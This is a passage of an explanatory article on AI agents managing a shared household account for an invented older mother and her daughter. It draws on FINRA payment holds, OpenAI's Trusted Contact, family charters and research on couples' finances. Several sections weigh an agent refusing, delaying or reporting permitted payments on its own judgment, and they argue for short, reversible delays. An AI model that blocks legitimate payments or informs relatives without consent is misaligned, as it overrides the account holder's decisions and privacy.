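|---|---|---|---|
| US brokerage firms | Customers 65 and over, or impaired adults | 55 business days, or longer if an agency asks | In force |
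| US brokerage firms, for suspected fraud | Customers of any age | 10 business days | Proposed |
| US mutual funds that opt in | Investors 65 and over, or impaired adults | 25 business days, or longer with official approval | Passed by Congress, unsigned on November 19 |
| Texas banks | Older or disabled customers | 40 business days, if an agency asks | In force |
| UK banks | Customers of any age | End of the fourth business day after the order | In force |

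### Do holds and trusted contacts reduce losses?

Evidence that FINRA's measures work is limited. In a 2020 review, FINRA called them helpful and effective, but it relied on feedback from people involved and did not compare losses. Its January 2026 notice doesn't estimate how much money holds or trusted contacts have saved. In the notice, FINRA acknowledges that some customers may feel a hold burdens them more than it protects them, and that it can't estimate the size of that burden either.

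The notice shows that cases take a long time. In a 2020 survey of brokerage firms, about 53% said they had been unable to resolve a matter within 25 business days. For matters that took longer, 59% of respondents said the average was 51 to 100 business days. Firms also report that some authorities don't answer their requests for updates. A hold can therefore expire before anyone has established what happened, and extending it doesn't speed up the investigation.

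To get better evidence, researchers would need to compare similar suspicious payments with and without a hold and follow the customers for several months, because a scammer may persuade Ruth to use another account. They would also need to count the genuine payments that firms delayed.

Holds may also come too late to prevent most of the damage. Dory Wiley, who runs the financial firm Commerce Street Holdings, argues from experience rather than measurement that wealth managers have typically missed three or four warning signs by the time a suspicious withdrawal reaches a fund company (Greenberg, 2026, *How advisors build guardrails against elder financial exploitation*).

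### OpenAI's Trusted Contact

ChatGPT also has a feature called Trusted Contact. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (May 7, 2026) describes it as an optional alert for adults who may be at risk of harming themselves, so it is unrelated to money.

The user names one adult as a contact, who must accept the invitation within a week. If automated monitoring detects that the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. Trained staff then review the situation, and OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour. If they agree that the concern may be serious, the contact gets a short message with the general reason and a suggestion to check in. The message doesn't include any of the chat. Either person can end the arrangement at any time.

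OpenAI's current help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, describes the trigger as talk of suicide instead of self-harm. It also confirms that no conversation goes to human review without the warning to the user. The contact is tied to the ChatGPT account, which is a problem for people who share a login. If Ruth told ChatGPT on Dana's phone that she wanted to die, the alert would presumably name Dana and go to the contact Dana chose.

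#### Extending it to finances

Some of this design would work well for financial matters, especially the human review and the short message. A contact could learn that Ruth might like to talk about a payment, without learning the amount or the recipient. But OpenAI would have to change most of the rest.

- **The trigger:** People in despair often describe it themselves. A victim of exploitation may not know about it, and the exploiter may be the one typing. The software would have to rely on weaker signs, so reviewers would see many more false alarms.
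- **The review:** A reviewer can read a worrying message in minutes but can't learn from it whether Ruth promised Dana the money last year. Someone would have to talk to Ruth.
- **The warning:** Telling the user first respects their privacy when the user is the person at risk. On Dana's login, it would warn Dana. FINRA's exception for suspects is safer.
- **The contact:** Ruth should choose the contact for her own money, whoever owns the login. Someone who receives a suicide alert seldom profits from it, but Mark could use an alert about Dana to argue for control of the account. A second contact from outside the family would help.

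An alert also doesn't stop a payment, so the payment would need a short delay too. OpenAI couldn't rely on the Senior Safe Act for protection, because it covers institutions such as banks, brokers and insurers. Most states separately protect people who report suspected elder abuse to the authorities in good faith, but a private message to Ruth's son isn't such a report.

### When protection causes harm

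FINRA allows joint owners and holders of a power of attorney to be trusted contacts, so the contact may be the exploiter. Ruth might well name Dana, who lives with her and answers the phone. The firm can choose not to contact Dana once it suspects her, but until then she could explain away every concern. A bank or an AI agent should therefore consider a contact's reassurance but still ask Ruth privately. When a customer has no trusted contact on file, some firms' contracts and some state laws let the firm call another relative or associate. The same option would be useful when the firm suspects the only contact. NASAA has asked FINRA to clarify how firms should verify trusted contacts.

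Notifying a joint owner can put someone in danger. Suppose a woman planning to leave an abusive husband moves $3,000 from their joint account to a new account in her own name. The payment is urgent, secret and to a new payee, much like a scam. FINRA's January draft of the delay for customers of all ages would require a firm to notify everyone authorized on the account within two business days, unless they were unavailable or the firm reasonably believed they were involved in the fraud. The husband isn't involved in a fraud, so the firm could end up telling him about the money. An AI agent shouldn't automatically alert one partner to the other's payment. It should ask the person making the payment a neutral question and pay promptly if she confirms. If the agent runs on her husband's login, she would be safer dealing with a bank where he has no account.

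A delay can also leave the rent unpaid. Letting regular bills through mostly prevents this, but the rent payment itself can look suspicious when the landlord has changed banks, because scammers use the same story. A 15-business-day hold would make the tenant three weeks late. Phoning the landlord on the number in the lease could settle the question in minutes, so whoever delays the payment should suggest that first and finish checking before the rent is due. Britain requires banks to cover interest and charges caused by their delays, which gives them a reason to hurry. A company that sells AI agents could promise the same, though covering a late fee won't help a tenant who has already lost the apartment.

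### Should software police families?

Many people would object to any of this. Families lend money informally, argue about it and give it away for reasons no outsider could follow. A company that expects more blame for one theft than for a hundred humiliating questions will tend to interfere too much, and households that pool their money may get the most questions. Ruth didn't ask the agent to protect her, and Dana, who wanted help with the bills, may reasonably resent software that treats her as a suspect in her own home.

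This objection is persuasive against software that refuses payments or reports relatives on its own judgment, but weaker against a short delay. Unlike a veto, a delay leaves the decision with Ruth and gives her time to make it without someone standing over her. If she confirms the payment, it goes out a day late, but if the agent pays at once and the suspicion was right, she may never get the money back.

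But the reply works only if the delay is short and reversible. It should cover one payment, end as soon as Ruth freely confirms, and come with a clear explanation and a person to complain to. A hold of 145 business days, almost seven months, would amount to a refusal for a 79-year-old who wants to help a friend with dental work. A regulated firm with a reported case and trained investigators may sometimes need weeks, but an AI agent has neither. One business day is usually enough for the agent to suggest that Ruth call her bank. After that, it should either pay or openly decline and leave the decision to Ruth and the bank.

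## Rules a family can set in advance

If Ruth and Dana had agreed last year on how much either of them could spend alone, the AI agent could have checked Dana's $20,000 request against that limit instead of guessing what Ruth wanted. Wealthy families have long made agreements like this, often to stop quarrels from breaking up a business. *Family Companies and Family Constitutions* (Fleischer, 2023) traces early versions to the late Middle Ages.

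### What wealthy families do

Some rich families have a family office, a private firm that invests their money, pays their bills and keeps their records. Its staff may get conflicting instructions from several relatives, much as Dana's AI agent does. Families and their offices use a mix of methods to deal with this:

- **A family charter**, also called a family constitution, is a written statement of what the family wants and how it will make decisions. According to FFI's *Family constitutions to guide founders, owners, families and advisors*, it can even define who counts as family, which matters when a stepson or a former wife asks for money.
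- **A family council** is a small group of relatives who meet regularly and make decisions for the rest.
- **A spending policy** sets the total before anyone asks for a share. A family might spend 3% a year of its fund's average value over the past three years. If the fund averaged $40 million, that would be $1.2 million.
- **Two-person approval** means that one person prepares a payment and another releases it. A thief then needs an accomplice, and a second person has a chance to catch honest mistakes.
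- **An outside tie-breaker**, such as an independent trustee, decides when relatives can't.
- **A scheduled review** makes the family reconsider its rules every few years, or after a death or a marriage.

### Which rules are legally binding

Most family charters depend on goodwill. Family Business United, a British resource for family firms, says they are not normally legally binding, though over time a charter may gain so much moral weight that nobody would consider breaking it. *Facets of Family Constitutions* explains that a single constitution can mix enforceable obligations with moral commitments and social agreements. In *Discussion Report Part 4: Legal Research II*, Fleischer reports the law professor Susanne Kalss's view that whether a constitution is legally binding in Austria depends on the particular document.

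A family that wants to be able to enforce a rule therefore usually repeats it somewhere else:

| Practice | What can make it binding |
|---|---|
| Charter | A contract or the family company's own rules, if they include the same terms |
| Council | Powers that the owners or trustees formally give it |
| Spending policy | The terms of a trust that holds the money |
| Two-person approval | Account terms that the bank agrees to enforce |
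| Outside tie-breaker | An arbitration agreement or the terms of a trust |
| Scheduled review | An expiry date in a binding document |

An informal page of rules could still affect Ruth's legal position. It would be good evidence that Mark knew her expectations, which bind him as her proxy. If the page records that Ruth's deposits remain hers, Dana would find it harder to argue later that they were gifts. But a careless line such as "we share everything equally" might help Dana claim half the account.

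There is little good evidence that family charters and councils prevent disputes. Families tend to keep their charters private, and the advisers who draft them have a commercial reason not to share their work. Comparing families with and without a charter doesn't settle the question, because relatives who can agree on one probably got along better to begin with, and nobody seems to have run a trial that randomly assigned families to write one.

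The case for two-person approval depends less on such studies, because the rule directly stops one person from moving money alone. But it works only if the second person is free to refuse. If Dana can pressure her mother, Ruth, into approving anything, requiring Ruth's approval adds little except a record that she agreed.

An ordinary household can adopt the spending limits, the second approval, the tie-breaker and the review date with almost no effort or expense. It doesn't need a council or an investment formula.

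### How couples run their money

Most couples already have rules about money, even if they're unwritten. The British sociologist Jan Pahl described three systems in *Patterns of Money Management within Marriage* (1980). In the whole wage system, one partner hands over their pay and the other manages it. In the allowance system, one partner gives the other a fixed sum for housekeeping and controls the rest. In the pooling system, both put their money together. Pahl drew partly on a study of women whose marriages had broken down because of violence.

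Later researchers added a system for couples who manage their money independently. Hu, in *Divergent Gender Revolutions*, used surveys of 11,730 British couples to compare generations, grouping them by the woman's year of birth:

| Who manages the money | Woman born before 1950 | Woman born in 1980 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Both, jointly | About 48% | About 48% |
| Each partner, with some or all of it separate | 2.8% | 14.6% |
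| The man, who gives the woman a housekeeping allowance | 12.4% | 1.8% |
| The man, except for the woman's spending money | 9.4% | 16.4% |
| The woman, in most cases except for the man's spending money | 27.9% | 18.8% |

Managing money is different from controlling it. A woman on a housekeeping allowance may pay every bill but have little say over the household's money, most of which her husband keeps. Hu calls this "back-seat" management by the man. An AI agent that assumed that whoever pays the bills is in charge would misread this couple.

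An AI agent could also get a different answer from each partner. Hu repeated the analysis with the women's answers and then the men's, because partners may describe the same arrangement differently. The overall results held up, but an agent serves one couple at a time and usually asks only the user of record.

#### An experiment with newlyweds

Couples who pool their money tend to be happier, but happy couples may be more willing to pool. To test whether pooling makes couples happier, Olson, Rick and colleagues (2023), in *Common Cents*, ran an experiment with 230 engaged or newly married couples. All of them started with separate accounts and agreed that they might have to change. The researchers randomly assigned couples to merge their money in a joint account, keep it separate, or choose for themselves, then surveyed them six times over two years.

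Relationship quality held steady in the couples who merged their money but declined in those who kept separate accounts and in those who could choose, most of whom also kept their money separate. The questions about relationship quality covered affection and conflict, including whether someone had shouted at their partner in the last three months. Olson and colleagues found support for three explanations: merging made partners feel better about how they handled money, brought their financial goals closer together, and made them less likely to expect something back for every favor.

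This is much stronger evidence than a comparison of couples who chose their own arrangements, but it has limits. The couples rated their own relationships and knew which arrangement they had. A fifth of them didn't finish, according to Indiana University's *Married couples who merge finances may be happier, stay together longer* (2023). The dropouts included many who had separated after not merging their accounts. Losing those couples would, if anything, make separate accounts look better than they were. The participants were also 28 years old on average and in their first marriage.

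*Why did you spend money on that?* examined survey answers from Swedes aged 60 and over who lived with a partner, and found that those who pooled all their money had fewer conflicts about it. This study wasn't an experiment, so couples who already got along may have been more likely to pool their money. Neither study covered a parent and an adult child, and Ruth and Dana's closeness is no reason to assume that a shared account will affect them as it affected newlyweds.

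Scott Rick, one of the researchers on the newlywed experiment, recommends that couples keep a separate account for each partner as well as a joint account. In The Conversation's *How much do you need to know about how your spouse spends*, Rick says each partner should know roughly how much the other spends, but not on what. Rick calls this "financial translucency" and argues that it avoids pointless fights over lattes and hobbies. The experiment didn't test this combination of accounts. Rick also accepts that a couple in serious trouble may need full transparency.

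These findings suggest two cautions about adding an AI agent to a joint account. Rick values joint accounts because they give both partners immediate and equal access, which becomes less equal if the agent follows instructions from only one partner's login. The agent could also encourage the scorekeeping that merging finances seemed to reduce. A running tally of who paid for which groceries would be useful in a lawsuit, but reading it every evening could harm a good relationship. Ruth and Dana could have the agent keep the tally and open it only if they disagree about who owns the money.

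### Who sees what

When Dana connects the joint account to her AI agent, she also shares Ruth's payments. In NYU Tandon's *ChatGPT Is Ready to Connect to Your Bank Accounts*, Bellini, the researcher who studied financial abuse by partners, warns that linking a joint account can expose a spouse's financial information without their consent. The warning also covers children's custodial accounts and the revealing profiles ChatGPT could build from bank data. It now applies to Google's Gemini assistant too, which in November 2026 began letting people connect bank accounts to analyze their spending, though not to make purchases (Bonk, 2026, *Google now lets people connect Gemini to their bank accounts*).

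Connecting the joint account to an AI agent reduces Ruth's privacy, even though Dana could already read the statements. Few people study a year of their mother's pharmacy bills, but an agent can sort them in seconds and suggest what illness she has. The company that runs the agent also gets the data. A co-owner should therefore have a say before anyone connects the account.

#### What older people hide from their children

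Lee, Deshields and colleagues (2025) found in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that older people may not want everyone who helps them to know everything, although families often assume that every helper should. They interviewed ten pairs of people three times each over about three weeks. Each pair consisted of a low-income adult aged 64 to 86 with memory or thinking problems and an unpaid helper. Five of the helpers were friends or neighbors, three were partners, one was a grandson and one was a daughter.

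The older adults decided what each helper knew. A neighbor who drove someone to an appointment usually learned the time and place, but not the reason. Many participants told friends about needs they hid from their adult children. An 86-year-old who used a wheelchair needed help getting dressed every day, so she left her front door unlocked for her neighbors. She kept this from her son because she wanted to stay independent and he was busy with work and three children.

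Another participant left checks, cash and a note of personal details by the front door so neighbors running her bank errands wouldn't need to enter the bedroom. An AI agent could make that errand safer. But if it automatically reported the errand to her children, she might go back to leaving cash by the door.

Secrecy also had drawbacks. Participants skipped meals, canceled appointments and let their homes become dangerously cluttered, and their helpers often said nothing. Lee and colleagues suggest that an AI agent could notice neglected tasks early, but they don't assume that it should tell everyone. The study was small and didn't ask participants what they would want from an AI agent, but it still gives a good reason to ask Ruth what Mark and Dana may know, instead of copying both of them on everything.

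#### Four principles for household AI agents

In *Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety*, Wen, Liu and Yao (2025) asked 13 parent-teenager pairs to imagine AI agents at home. They interviewed each person separately, then brought each pair back a week later for a two-hour session. The families wanted a separate household manager, tutor and family therapist, each of which would keep what it learned to itself, rather than one agent that knew everything. One father compared this to a human therapist, whose knowledge doesn't automatically belong to anyone else.

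From these sessions, Wen and colleagues derived four privacy principles. The examples in the last column apply them to Ruth:

| Principle | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Memory segregation | Each AI agent has a separate memory | Ruth's questions about her health stay out of the bill-paying agent's history |
| Conversational consent | The agent asks before it shares something | It asks Ruth whether it may tell Dana about a late bill |
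| Selective sharing | It passes on only what the other person needs | Dana learns that Ruth has set aside $3,000, but not what for |
| Progressive memory | It gradually forgets most things and keeps what matters for safety | It deletes old shopping lists but remembers a scam caller's number |

The principles are sensible, but nobody in the study used such a system. The families were mostly well-off, and the children were between 13 and 15. Wen and colleagues would also let parents decide which dangers the therapist must report to them. Before reporting, the therapist would warn the teenager and encourage them to raise the matter themselves. That warning would suit Ruth too. But Dana has no parental authority over her mother, so Ruth should decide what the agent reports about her.

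Ruth needs a separate login so that her private messages never reach Dana's AI agent. Telling the agent to keep them secret isn't enough, because AI models sometimes leak secrets in long conversations.

### A rule sheet for Ruth, Dana and Mark

Suppose Ruth and Dana each have their own login to the AI agent, and the family writes the following page. Joan is Ruth's former colleague, a retired bookkeeper whom both women trust and who will inherit nothing. Joan, the family and all the amounts are invented.

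**Rules for the joint account, January 1 to December 31, 2027**

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Regular bills | The AI agent pays the companies on a list that Ruth and Dana have both approved. It asks them first if a bill is more than 25% above normal. |
| Small purchases | Ruth and Dana may each order household purchases of up to $300, with a limit of $600 each per month. |
| Larger purchases | Ruth and Dana must both approve. |
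| Emergencies | Either may spend up to $2,000 per quarter on urgent repairs or medical care, and must tell the other the same day. |
| Gifts and loans | Ruth decides what to give or lend from her own money. Joan checks with her in private before any payment to a relative. |
| Dana's money | Dana may take back what remains of her $6,000 at any time, after telling Ruth. |
| Mark | He gives the AI agent no orders while Ruth can decide, unless she asks him to. |
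| Who sees what | Ruth and Dana get the same monthly list of payments. Mark gets only totals, and Ruth can stop them. Nobody sees another person's chats. |
| Deadlock | Bills continue and the disputed money stays where it is. After three days, either woman can ask Joan, who can settle household purchases of up to $2,000. Above that, no agreement means no purchase. |
| If Ruth loses capacity | If a qualified professional finds that she can't make a particular decision, Mark makes it for her, within his power of attorney. He can't approve anything that benefits him or his family. Joan starts getting the monthly list. |
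| Review and ending | The family reviews the rules every three months. Either woman can end them in writing. If the rules end or expire, the AI agent pays only regular bills. |

The monthly limit stops people from splitting a purchase. Without it, Dana could buy $3,000 worth of furniture in ten payments of $300. Between two reviews, she could spend at most $1,800 on small purchases and $2,000 on emergencies without asking Ruth, a total of about 6% of the account. The family could lower the limits or meet every month if it found this too risky, or raise the limits if it found the approvals tiresome. It should base the limits on how much it could afford to lose between reviews.

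The family should write the capacity rule while Ruth is well. Gresenz and colleagues cite earlier research showing that couples tend to change who handles the money late in the course of dementia, often after a diagnosis. They also found that one partner's dementia can damage the other's credit, so waiting puts both partners at risk. Ruth may also want her AI agent's role to change over time. Lee and colleagues describe interviews in which older adults expected an AI agent to support their independence at first and to work more closely with a caregiver as they declined. Ruth can decide in advance when that change should happen and who the caregiver should be.

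#### Making the rules work

Today's consumer AI agents can't enforce every rule on this page, and Dana could still use the bank's own app instead of the agent. Ruth can get more protection by limiting the money the agent can reach. If she moved $45,000 into an account in her own name, neither Dana nor Dana's AI agent could withdraw it, and $15,000 would be left for the household. Ruth could make the new account payable to Dana on death, so that Dana would still inherit the money.

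A bank balance is a crude limit, but it holds even if an AI model misinterprets the rules. The rules would then mainly govern the $15,000, where a mistake would do less damage.

### Dana asks for a week off

In March, Dana wants a vacation. She asks the AI agent to book a home aide for her mother, eight hours a day for five days at $35 an hour, which comes to $1,400. Under the rules, the request would go like this:

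1. The aide's agency isn't on the list of regular bills, and $1,400 is above the $300 limit. The payment isn't a gift to Dana, because it buys care for Ruth. Both women therefore have to approve it, and the AI agent asks Ruth through her own login.
2. Ruth refuses, because she doesn't want a stranger helping her dress. The agent tells Dana that Ruth hasn't approved the booking, but doesn't pass on the reason.
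3. After three days of arguing, Dana asks Joan to decide. The price is within Joan's $2,000 limit, so she could approve the payment. But these rules cover only money, and Joan can't make Ruth accept an aide.
4. Joan speaks to each woman alone. Ruth would let an old friend help her dress, and wouldn't mind an aide who came for three hours a day to cook and clean. That would cost $525.
5. Ruth and Dana both approve the new plan, and the agent pays. Mark's next summary includes $525 for care, with no mention of the argument.

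If a professional had found that Ruth couldn't make this decision, Mark would decide in her place. He should still ask what she wants, and he might well learn about the friend. But if the aide were Mark's wife, he couldn't approve the payment, and Joan would have to decide instead.

The deadlock rule favors whoever wants to spend less, because no agreement means no purchase. If the aide had cost $2,500, Ruth could have blocked the payment and Dana might have had no vacation. The rule is a reasonable default when most of the money is Ruth's, but it could be unfair to a daughter who provides unpaid care all year. The family could fix that at a review by agreeing on a yearly budget for time off.

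### Who writes the rules?

The main objection is that the strongest member of the family may write the rules. Even in business families, the founder's intentions and values typically shape the company's charter, says a practitioner cited in Fleischer's *Discussion Report Part 4: Legal Research III*. At home, Dana might type up the rules and explain them to her mother, Ruth, who might sign because she needs help getting to the doctor.

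A signed page could then make Ruth's position worse, because Dana, who was already spending too much, would have a document in which her mother agreed to it. The same could happen to a wife whose husband writes down her weekly allowance and has her sign.

It isn't always obvious who has the most power, either. Dana has the login and her mother depends on her, but Ruth has most of the money. Ruth could write rules that left Dana with nothing to live on while she cooked, drove and paid the bills.

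Separate consent would help with this. Before anyone signs, someone who gains nothing from the rules should go through them with each woman alone and ask what she would change. Joan could do this, though a lawyer would be better if the sums were large or either woman seemed afraid. If Ruth wants a lower limit for Dana, Joan can propose it as her own, so that Ruth doesn't have to.

Each woman also needs a private way to end the rules. Ruth should be able to do so by telling Joan or the bank, without giving a reason or typing anything Dana could read. Dana would soon notice that the AI agent had stopped making purchases, but Ruth could make other arrangements first, such as opening her own account. Under the rule sheet, the agent pays only the regular bills after the rules end. If it went back to obeying whoever had the login, Ruth would lose her protection by ending the rules.

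Expiry dates help people who find it hard to object. Ruth would have to confront her daughter to cancel an agreement with no end date, but if it expires in December, she can end it by doing nothing. Dana could still pressure her to renew it, so Joan should speak to each of them alone again before they renew.

These rules aren't enough when one partner controls the other through fear. The victim may be safer with a secret bank account than with any set of shared rules. But in families where people can still disagree safely, going without written rules would leave power with the strongest member, as it would with Dana, whose AI agent would follow Dana.
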